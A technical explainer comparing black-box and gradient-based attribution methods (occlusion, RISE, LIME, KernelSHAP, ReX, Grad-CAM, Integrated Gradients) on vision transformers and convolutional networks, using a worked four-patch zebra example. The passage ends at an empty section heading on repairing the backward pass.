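# Model-Agnostic Explanation Methods on Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks: How They Compare

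## Two kinds of image network and what an attribution map is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned to recognise. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Most classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so they return 1,000 scores. The scores don't show which parts of the picture produced them. An attribution map is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel or patch of the picture, that estimate how much each contributed to a given score. People use these maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier recognises ships by the ship or by the water around it.

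Researchers developed most of the methods for drawing these maps on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard design for image recognition. Since 2020 a second design, the vision transformer (ViT), has also become widely used, and people now run the same methods on it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the evidence about which methods work still comes from CNNs. To judge whether a method that does well on a CNN also does well on a ViT, one needs to know how each network turns pixels into scores, because many of the methods depend on those details.

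### From pixels to class scores

Both designs take in a picture, usually 224×224 pixels in three colours (150,528 numbers), and reduce it over many layers to a vector *h* of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. A final linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, with a separate set of weights for each class. The designs differ in how they compute *h*.

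A CNN processes an image with local filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 pixels by 3, that slides across the image and outputs one number at each position. The number is high where the pixels match the filter's pattern. The outputs of one filter form a feature map, which keeps the layout of the image. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack of feature maps. At intervals, the network halves the grid's width and height, so each cell summarises a larger region. In ResNet-50, a common reference CNN, the image ends up as 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells each.

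The network then averages each map over its 49 cells, a step known as global average pooling, and those 2,048 averages are *h*. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order can be swapped. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map *k* at cell (*i*, *j*) and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links map *k* to class *c*. Leaving out a constant, the score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

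The bracket on the right is the share of the score that came through cell (*i*, *j*), and the 49 shares add up to the full score. A CNN built this way therefore provides a coarse attribution map with almost no extra computation. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, trace the family of methods called class activation maps, or CAMs, back to a 2016 paper that used this link between the last grid and the scores. However, each cell of the last grid already draws on a large part of the picture, so a cell's share is only roughly the share of the pixels beneath it.

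A ViT splits an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network for text, to images by using patches in place of words. Its ViT-B/16 model (the "Base" size, with patches of 16×16 pixels) cuts a 224×224 image into 14×14 = 196 patches. A linear layer turns the 768 pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned position embedding to each token to mark where the patch was. It then adds a class token, a vector that represents no patch, to the front of the sequence. The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers.

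In each layer the tokens exchange information through attention. The layer computes three vectors from every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and the resulting update to token *i*, are

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. A CNN's filter weights are fixed after training. Attention weights come out differently for every picture. Each layer runs several such operations, or heads, in parallel, adds their combined output to the tokens it started with, and then passes each token separately through a small network of its own.

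After the last layer, a ViT's class scores depend only on the class token. The 196 patch tokens affect the prediction only through the information passed from them to the class token in the layers. A ViT therefore has no equivalent of the sum of 49 shares.

Vision transformers do not need a class token, which was carried over from text models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried dropping it and averaging over the patch tokens, as a ResNet averages over its grid. This version did very badly at first, but they traced the whole gap to the learning rate, and with a suitable rate both versions worked about equally well. An attribution method that has trouble with the class token therefore does not necessarily have trouble with attention.

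The other difference is locality. Every layer of a CNN has the two-dimensional layout of the image built in, and the image region that influences each cell grows gradually with depth. In a ViT, the layout is built in almost only at the step that cuts the image into patches. The position embeddings start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend across much of the image, while others attend mostly to nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads attend widely. After a few layers, a token that began as the top-left patch may therefore carry a good deal of information from elsewhere in the image.

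The two designs also tend to differ in their training, so comparing a CNN with a ViT often means comparing two training histories as well. ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or overtook ResNets only after pre-training on 14 to 300 million images. DeiT, a later version with the same layout, trains well on ImageNet alone, partly by learning from a CNN "teacher".

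### The later transformers

Designers soon put back some of what ViT had left out. The comparison studies use five of the resulting networks. All five work on a grid that shrinks in stages, as a CNN's does, and none has a class token.

- Swin (hierarchical) confines attention to windows of 7×7 tokens and shifts the windows in every second layer so that information can cross their borders. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, start from patches of 4×4 pixels on a 56×56 grid, merge them down to 7×7, and average over that last grid, which they found as accurate as using a class token.
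- PVT-v2 (hierarchical) lets each token attend across the whole image, but to a shrunken copy of it, which is cheaper. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *PVT v2*, also made the patches overlap, so that neighbouring tokens share pixels.
- MaxViT (multi-axis) alternates attention inside small windows with attention over a sparse grid of points spread across the whole image. Tu, Talebi and colleagues, in *MaxViT*, place a convolution ahead of both in every block.
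- MobileViT (convolution-transformer hybrid) uses convolutions for local detail and a small transformer inside the block to carry information across the image. In the version that Mehta and Rastegari (2021), in *MobileViT*, first described, the block keeps the spatial order of the pixels throughout.
- EfficientViT (linear attention) replaces the softmax in the attention formula with a simpler function, so that the cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens and not to its square.

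The last of these needs a closer look, since it changes attention itself and not just its reach. Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, measure the match between a query and a key by setting the negative entries of both to zero (the ReLU function) and taking the product. With row vectors, the update to token *i* becomes

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(q_i)\,\big(\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(k_j)^{\top} v_j\big)}{\mathrm{ReLU}(q_i)\,\big(\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(k_j)^{\top}\big)}.$$

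Neither sum over *j* depends on *i*, so the network saves work by computing both once and reusing them for every token. Without the exponential inside the softmax, however, the weights cannot concentrate sharply on a few tokens, and Cai and colleagues add convolutions to recover the local detail this loses. The network also never forms the full table of token-to-token weights, so methods that need that table cannot be used on it.

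The labels in brackets come from the 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, but the categories overlap. Tu and colleagues class MaxViT as a hybrid, and EfficientViT also contains convolutions. The benchmark uses the second version of MobileViT, for which Mehta and Rastegari (2022), in *Separable Self-attention for Mobile Vision Transformers*, replaced ordinary attention with a form that compares each token with a single learned vector and gives every token the same summary of the image. Its computation also grows linearly with the number of tokens, so this "hybrid" is a linear-attention network too, though of a different kind from EfficientViT.

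Swin's windows stop being local in its last stage, where the grid and the windows are both 7×7, so one window covers the entire image. PVT-v2-B2, the size used in the benchmark, likewise stops shrinking the keys and values in its last stage. If a method fails on a "linear-attention" network or works on a "windowed" one, we therefore can't tell from the label alone which part of the design was responsible.

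### What a map is, and what "model-agnostic" means

An attribution map is specific to one picture, one network and one class. A photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat", and the two should differ. Benchmarks commonly use the map for the class the network predicted. Some methods score every pixel, while others score a 7×7 or 14×14 grid and stretch it over the picture, which produces smooth blobs. Scores can also be negative, for regions that counted against the class. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before evaluating it. This makes the methods comparable but merges evidence for the class with evidence against it.

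A post-hoc method computes its map from a trained network without changing the network's architecture or training. The original CAM was post-hoc only for networks that already ended in global average pooling. Its successor, Grad-CAM, estimates the importance of each feature map from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if the values in that map changed slightly. Eshghi and colleagues credit this step with extending CAM to CNNs in general.

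Many post-hoc methods carry the description "model-agnostic", and the literature uses the word in two senses:

- In the strict sense, the method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It might cover parts of the picture and record how the score changes. What is inside the network could be anything.
- In the loose sense, the method runs on any differentiable classifier. It does read gradients or activations inside the network, but it does not require one particular architecture.

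The rest of this report uses "black-box" for the strict sense of "model-agnostic" and "white-box" for any method that uses a model's internals. Wherever "model-agnostic" itself appears, the report specifies which sense it means. The loose sense is harder to define. Nishankar and colleagues describe gradient, CAM and perturbation methods as largely "architecture-agnostic", though CAM methods need the ViT's tokens rearranged into a grid. Klein, Lüth and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, the LATEC benchmark paper. They run 14 attribution methods on both CNNs and transformers, and three attention-based methods on transformers only.

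A method can run on both networks without measuring quite the same quantity on each. Grad-CAM has the same name and code in both cases, but on ResNet-50 it uses the grid that feeds directly into the scores. On ViT-B/16, the final patch tokens don't affect the scores and so have no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore have to use the tokens from one block earlier, which still go through another round of attention before the scores are computed.

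### Why there is no answer key

We can't settle these questions by comparing each attribution map with a correct one, because no correct map exists for a real network, even though we can inspect every weight.

In a purely linear classifier, each pixel contributes its value times its weight, and these products sum to the score. Deep networks combine their inputs in ways that don't split up like this, so "contributed" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose an image has stripes in two patches, and a classifier gives "zebra" a score of 10 if it finds stripes in either patch and 0 if it finds them in neither. Covering one patch leaves the score at 10, so by that test each patch contributed 0. Showing one patch alone also gives a score of 10, so by that test each contributed 10. Dividing the credit evenly gives each patch 5. All three maps follow from sensible definitions, and studying the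 weights further would not determine which one to use.

Human labels don't supply the missing ground truth either. A box drawn around the ship records where the ship is, which may not be what the network used. If the network relied on the water, an accurate map highlights the water and so matches the box poorly. Klein and colleagues also start from the position that individual explanations have no clear "ground truth". Nishankar and colleagues add that ground truth independent of human judgement is rarely available outside synthetic settings, where the experimenters build the images and so control which parts can matter.

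Studies therefore judge maps by indirect criteria. Klein and colleagues use three: faithfulness (whether a map reflects what drives the network's output), robustness (whether it changes little when the picture changes slightly), and complexity (whether it is concise enough to understand). The 2026 benchmark adds how well the map lines up with the labelled object and how long it takes to compute. In the question above, "does well" can only mean scoring well on criteria like these.

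When a method scores lower on a ViT than on a CNN, the method may have stopped working, the criterion may behave differently on the ViT, or the two networks may differ in size and training as much as in architecture (ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters, ViT-B/16 about 86 million). Whether a method's maps remain good is also a separate question from whether the ranking of methods changes, because the ranking can stay the same even if every method gets worse.

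## Methods that only query the network

The four best-known black-box methods (occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP) all hide parts of the image and record the resulting score. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes part of the input, which output it records, and how it turns the results into one number per part. On images, the four black-box methods differ mainly in the last choice.

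*f*(*S*) is the class score when only the patches in the set *S* are visible and some fill value, such as black, covers the rest. As a running example, we use the striped picture again, cut into four patches. Patches 1 and 2 show zebra stripes, and patches 3 and 4 show grass. The network gives "zebra" a score of 0.9 if at least one striped patch is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Four patches have only 16 possible masks, so we can work out what each method would return.

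### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion covers one region, records how far the score falls, uncovers it and moves on. With *N* for the full set of patches, the score of patch *i* is

$$a_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The cover is usually a square window that slides across the picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64×64 window that moves 8 pixels at a time, which gives 21×21 = 441 positions on a 224×224 picture.

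On the zebra picture, occlusion gives every patch 0, even though the prediction depends entirely on the two striped patches. Covering one patch changes nothing because the other is enough to support the prediction. A window large enough to cover both would produce a drop of 0.8. Occlusion can therefore detect redundant evidence when it is side by side, but it would miss two zebras at opposite edges of the picture.

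### Averaging over random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, hides many regions at once. It draws a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, with each cell equally likely to be either, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random offset. Multiplying the picture by this mask darkens about half of it, with soft edges. The network scores the masked picture, and the procedure starts again with a new mask. A pixel's score is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible:

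$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N_m\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N_m} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

Here *I* is the image, *λ* is a pixel, *M<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th of *N<sub>m</sub>* masks, and E[*M*] is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible.

Patch 1 of the zebra picture is visible in 8 of the 16 masks, and all 8 score 0.9. Patch 3, which is grass, is also visible in 8 masks. Six of those show at least one striped patch, so its average is (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.7. RISE therefore gives the highest scores to both striped patches, but it also gives the grass 0.7.

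That 0.7 is the average score over all 16 masks. Where the picture is irrelevant, a raw RISE map falls to the score of a typical half-hidden picture rather than to zero, which is why raw maps look diffuse. Subtracting this average would correct the map computed from all 16 masks. With a random sample of masks, however, subtraction leaves the sampling noise in place, and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 magnifies that noise. The true gap between stripes and grass is 0.2. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.11 with 100 random masks and about 0.02 with 4,000.

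### Fitting a simple model to the masks

LIME fits a small linear model to the masked pictures. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME greys out random subsets of them and records the scores. It then looks for the linear function *g*(*z*) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *w<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>* that minimises

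$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if superpixel *i* is visible and 0 if not, and *D*(*z*) is the distance from the full picture. The fitted weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the superpixel's score. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues select a few superpixels first (ten in their image example) and fit weights only to those.

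LIME's scores depend heavily on how quickly *π* falls off. If all 16 masks of the zebra picture count equally, the fit gives each striped patch 0.4 and the grass 0. Each striped patch gets 0.27 if every hidden patch halves a mask's weight, and 0.07 if every hidden patch cuts the weight to a tenth. A narrow neighbourhood brings LIME's scores closer to occlusion's because, close to the full picture, hiding a striped patch changes nothing.

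Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the regression and replaced LIME's hand-picked weights. KernelSHAP, their method, estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Reveal the patches one by one in random order. A patch's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when its turn comes. For *M* patches,

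$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

In half of all orders patch 1 comes before patch 2 and raises the score by 0.8. In the other half it adds nothing, so it gets 0.4, as does patch 2. The values always sum to the difference between the full and the empty picture, here 0.8. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear fit recovers exactly these numbers if a mask with |*z*| visible patches has the weight

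$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

For four patches, the weight is 1/4 for masks that show one or three patches and 1/8 for masks that show two. The empty and full pictures have infinite weight, so the fit must match the network's output on both. LIME gives more weight to nearly complete pictures, while this kernel weights nearly empty ones just as heavily.

| Method, over all 16 masks | Patch 1 (stripes) | Patch 2 (stripes) | Patch 3 (grass) | Patch 4 (grass) |
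|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, raw | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| LIME, weight halved per hidden patch | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

### What the user has to choose

The full calculation is infeasible for real images. With 49 regions there are about 560 trillion possible masks, so everyone uses a sample of them, and the settings then affect the results.

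Masking large regions changes the score noticeably but produces a coarse map. Smaller regions can give a more detailed map, but each has less effect on the score, so the user needs more masks to separate that effect from noise. Superpixels follow the edges of objects, which makes tidy maps if the segmentation is good. Petsiuk and colleagues blamed superpixels for LIME's weaker results in their own comparison. Their deletion test blanks out pixels from the highest-scored down and averages the class score along the way, so lower is better. Their insertion test reveals pixels in the same order, so higher is better. On ResNet-50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727, LIME 0.694 and the sliding window 0.662. However, RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME only 1,000, so superpixels may not explain the whole difference.

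No fill value is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often recognise what is under a small blurred area. RISE fills with zeros and LIME with grey. Lundberg and Lee's definition requires averaging over plausible values of the hidden pixels. They justify filling in a single average value instead by assuming independent features and a linear model, but deep networks are generally nonlinear.

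Occlusion gives the same map every time, while maps from the other three methods vary between runs when they use sampling. Petsiuk and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.0006 in the ResNet-50 insertion score over three runs, but that score is an average over many images, so errors in single maps largely cancel. Their failure cases include maps with blotches in the background, which they attribute partly to using too few masks. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Running a method twice with different random seeds is an easy way to check a single map.

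It doubles the number of network runs, though. The settings above require between 441 and 8,000 runs per picture, whereas a simple gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

### Searching for a small set that is enough

Often the user only wants to know which few regions are enough for the prediction. For the zebra picture, either patch 1 or patch 2 is enough on its own. Several newer methods search directly for such sets of regions.

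*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) introduced ReX, which divides the image into four parts and tests every combination of them, replacing the rest of the image with a fill value. It gives credit to the parts in combinations that keep the original class, then divides those parts further and repeats the process. After 20 rounds, each starting from a different random partition, it adds pixels back in order of credit until the network returns the original class. This last step tests the pixels on the network, whereas LIME relies on its fitted model. ReX can require a lot of computation, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives an upper bound that grows with the number of pixels times the number of starting partitions.

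The result is a sufficient set that is only approximately the smallest. Adding other pixels from the image to this set can still change the class. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a set of pixels that ResNet-50 classifies as a ladybug, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the classification to a newt. They therefore also compute "complete" sets, which are enough on their own to produce the class and whose removal changes it. In the zebra picture, the complete set is patches 1 and 2 together.

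*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMA, which ranks image regions by greedy search. LIMA divides the image into 49 superpixels, tests each one on an otherwise blank canvas and keeps the best. It then repeatedly tests each remaining superpixel alongside those already kept and adds the best one. To save queries, it fills in the bottom of the ranking at the same time. Its objective mainly rewards regions that strengthen the evidence for the class when visible and weaken it when hidden. Chen and colleagues call LIMA black-box, but it isn't strictly so, because it measures this evidence using the network's final features and, on ordinary classifiers, the weights of the last layer.

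They compared it with RISE and KernelSHAP on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network. One of the networks, Vision Mamba, passes information along the sequence of patches through a running state instead of attention.

| Network | KernelSHAP (deletion / insertion) | RISE (deletion / insertion) | LIMA (deletion / insertion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.11 / 0.49 | 0.06 / 0.65 |
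| ViT-L | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.19 / 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.74 |
| Swin-L | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.33 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.76 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.70 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row on both tests, which is decent evidence that the advantage of searching isn't peculiar to CNNs. The size of the advantage is harder to trust, partly because LIMA chooses regions by something very close to what insertion and deletion measure, so it should do well on them. On a third test with ResNet-101, which correlates the scores of hidden regions with the drop that hiding them causes, LIMA reached 0.42 and a plain gradient map 0.46. The query budgets also differed. LIMA used up to 1,660 queries, KernelSHAP 1,000 and RISE 500, which is a sixteenth of what Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE on ResNet-50.

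Greedy search rescores every remaining region at every step, so the number of queries grows with the square of the number of regions. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to linear growth by rescoring only the promising candidates, with a small loss in faithfulness. They also show that the usual mathematical justification for greedy search, that each region adds less the later it is added, fails for objectives like LIMA's that combine the effect of showing a set of regions with the effect of hiding it. Under such an objective, a region adds as much when it comes last as when it comes first, so its contribution could not shrink along the way without growing again later.

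The other weakness of greedy search is that it can miss evidence that works only in combination. Suppose the score rose to 0.9 only when patches 1 and 2 were both visible. No single patch would raise the score, so a greedy search that scores only the visible part would have to pick its first patch arbitrarily. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which avoids this by sampling whole sets of a fixed size, keeping the best-scoring ones and shifting its sampling towards the regions they contain.

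### Why the same code can give better maps on one network than another

Occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP and ReX are all black-box methods, so they run on any classifier without changes. Nishankar and colleagues could apply the first three to all eight of their backbones, but their two attention-based methods work only on ViT-B/16.

The same method can produce maps of different quality on different networks. A second network might recognise the zebra from patch 1 only. Occlusion would then give patch 1 a score of 0.8 and every other patch 0, which is a perfect map. On the first network, the same code returned a blank map for the same picture. The quality of the map depends on how the network combines its evidence, which differs between networks.

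CNNs and ViTs also react differently to blanked-out regions, so the same mask does not test them in quite the same way. The masks are also not aligned with a ViT's patch grid. Each cell of a RISE mask is 32 pixels wide, or two ViT-B/16 patches, but the random shift and soft edges leave many patches partly covered.

Chen and colleagues also tested HSIC-Attribution, which uses random masks as RISE does but scores a region by the statistical dependence between its visibility and the output. On deletion, it beats RISE on ResNet-101 (0.087 against 0.110) but loses to it on Swin-L (0.359 against 0.334), so the ranking of the two methods depends on the network. Comparing one method's scores across networks is riskier. RISE's deletion score is about three times as high on Swin-L as on ResNet-101, but this may only be because Swin-L's prediction changes more slowly as regions are removed, whatever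 their order.

Black-box methods may transfer between architectures better than some white-box ones. Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels by Grad-CAM and counted how many they needed to recover the class. They needed about 2,600 on ResNet-50 and 30,500, or 61% of the image, on the small Swin-T. They say that ReX and LIME don't have this problem, but the figures they quote for those two (about 2,200 and 7,000 pixels) are averages across three networks.

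The size of ReX's sets varies from network to network, but CNNs and transformers don't form separate groups. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average set covered about 5% of the picture on EVA Giant, a ViT with a billion parameters, and 5 to 8% on ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. It covered 10 to 16% on the ordinary ViTs, 13 to 14% on ResNet-152 and 23 to 25% on Inception, an older CNN family. A small set may mean that the network needs little evidence, or only that it can still classify a mostly blank picture.

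The sets from different networks also overlapped little, with an average similarity between 0.14 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the networks concentrate on different pixels. They may well be right, but the zebra picture shows that even two identical networks could produce sets with no overlap, if one search found patch 1 and the other found patch 2. They used the same random seed throughout, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each network's outputs guide the search after the first cut.

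## Methods that read inside the network

Black-box methods run the network many times on partly hidden images. A white-box method can get related information from one backward pass, which is also used in training. This pass takes roughly as long as a few forward passes and gives the derivative of the class score with respect to each of the 150,528 input values and every intermediate feature and attention weight.

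### Gradients at the pixels

Write *f*(*x*) for the class score of picture *x*. The plain gradient map, also called saliency, gives pixel *i* the score

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

This measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, and sensitivity can be zero even where the network depends on a region. In the zebra picture, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the visibility of the two striped patches, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose that

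$$f = 0.1 + 0.8\,(s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2).$$

This gives the same scores as before whenever each patch is either hidden or fully visible. The derivative with respect to *s*₁ is 0.8(1 − *s*₂), which is 0 on the full picture. The gradient map is therefore blank, like the occlusion map.

Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value, $a_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. A patch's score is the sum over its pixels and colours. On a linear classifier, this product is the input value times its weight, which is its exact contribution to the output, and the sign shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class. The score is still 0 on the zebra picture.

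Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a fill image *x*′ to the picture:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If both striped patches fade in together, the derivative falls steadily from 0.8 to 0. Its average is 0.4, so each striped patch gets a score of 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. For any differentiable network, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

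The fill image matters here as much as it does for masking. A pixel that equals the fill value always gets a score of 0, so with a black fill image a zebra's black stripes get no credit, even if the network uses them. Networks usually rescale their inputs by ImageNet's average colour, so a fill image of zeros is usually a uniform image of that colour, not black.

In practice the integral is a sum over a few steps. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 steps, which on the zebra picture would give 0.38 per striped patch instead of 0.40. The error can be far larger on a real transformer. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) used 50 steps on seven large transformers and found that the scores missed their required total by 6.2 on average. It also proves that a fixed number of steps cannot rule out this kind of instability.

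Expected Gradients replaces the single fill image with many, usually drawn from the training data *D*:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each sample needs one random fill image, one random point on the line and one gradient. Software libraries call this method GradientSHAP and often add noise to the picture. The name refers to Shapley values, which the method approximates only under further assumptions, such as independent pixels.

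SmoothGrad averages the gradient over *n* copies of the picture with random noise added:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead of their mean. SmoothGrad removes jitter from the map, but the zebra map stays blank because noise around the full picture moves the derivative up as often as down, which keeps the average at 0. Users also have to choose the noise level σ.

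None of these formulas refers to the network's architecture, so all of them run unchanged on a CNN or a ViT.

### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM works on a grid of features inside the network. It first computes a weight for each feature map *k* by averaging the gradient over the map's *Z* cells, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

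ResNet-50 averages its last 7×7 grid, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, $w^c_k/49$. The class score is then exactly the sum of 49 shares, one per cell, and the Grad-CAM map keeps the positive shares and sets the rest to zero. The same holds for Swin, which also averages its last 7×7 grid, provided the grid is taken after the final normalisation. Other methods in the family compute the weights differently. For example, Eshghi and colleagues describe Score-CAM, which masks the picture with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight.

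A ViT has no such grid, but one can make a substitute by dropping the class token and arranging a layer's 196 patch tokens in 14 rows of 14. ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers per token, so this gives 768 feature maps.

The last layer, though the obvious choice, gives a blank map. Its patch tokens come after the final attention step and can no longer affect the score, so their gradients, and therefore all the weights $\alpha^c_k$, are exactly zero.

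Nishankar and colleagues follow the usual recipe and take the tokens as they enter the last block's attention, just after that block's first normalisation. From there the patch tokens can still reach the class token, by one route through the value vectors and another through the keys, which help set the attention weights. Along the value route, the gradient at patch *j* is

$$\sum_h a^h_{\mathrm{cls},j}\,u^h,$$

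where $a^h_{\mathrm{cls},j}$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch *j* in head *h*, and $u^h$ is a vector that is the same for every patch. Grad-CAM averages this over the patches, which replaces each patch's own attention weight with the head's mean. The key route mostly averages out too. Attention weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, and over all 197 tokens the effects cancel.

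On this ViT layer, Grad-CAM therefore assigns a patch a high score if its token points in a direction that raises the class score, even if the class token gave it almost no attention. The patch's score reflects its token's content more than how much of that content reached the class token.

"Grad-CAM on a ViT" can also mean a version that treats the heads of the last attention layer as the feature maps. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) compare their method with this version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, and Achtibat and colleagues also use it. It works on attention weights rather than token contents, so a low score for one version of Grad-CAM is weak evidence about the other. The variant Grad-CAM++ has a further problem on some ViTs because it divides by a sum of higher derivatives that can come close to zero.

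### Why gradients go wrong in a transformer

A CNN with ReLU activations behaves as a linear function plus a constant near any given image. Input×Gradient divides the linear part among the pixels but leaves out the constant, which comes from the network's bias terms. FullGrad extends Input×Gradient to include the bias terms, so its scores on such a network add up exactly to the class score. Mehri and colleagues prove this equality for networks built from convolutions, average pooling, batch normalisation and ReLU, and show that it does not hold with several standard transformer layers.

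With attention, Input×Gradient scores no longer add up to the model's output, because attention multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the picture. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*·*x* and *x* = 3, the output is 9 but Input×Gradient gives 3 × 6 = 18, because the derivative counts both factors in full. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that in an attention head with suitably centred inputs, the error grows with the covariance between the tokens and the query-key products that set those weights. Some heads therefore get too much weight in the map and others too little.

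Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It shifts and rescales each token so that its numbers have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Doubling every number in a token *x* barely changes the output of layer normalisation. A small step in the direction of *x* therefore has almost no effect, so the Input×Gradient scores of the token's numbers nearly cancel when added up. Ali and colleagues find that only a fraction $1 - \sigma^2/(\varepsilon+\sigma^2)$ of the total score passes back through the layer. With a variance σ² of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. Skip connections carry some of the signal around most normalisation layers, but not around the last one, which a ViT applies to the class token just before the classifier.

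Some CNNs have these layers too. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation and GELU activations, which also multiply two functions of the input, so the argument about ResNet-50 doesn't apply to it.

Scores that add up correctly can still form a noisy map. In deep networks, gradients can change almost at random between nearly identical inputs, which is called gradient shattering. Achtibat and colleagues note that this also affects CNNs with ReLU, where the scores do add up correctly. They found the effect pronounced in ViTs but saw no visible noise in language models, and they suspect this is because text is discrete.

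### Repairing the backward pass

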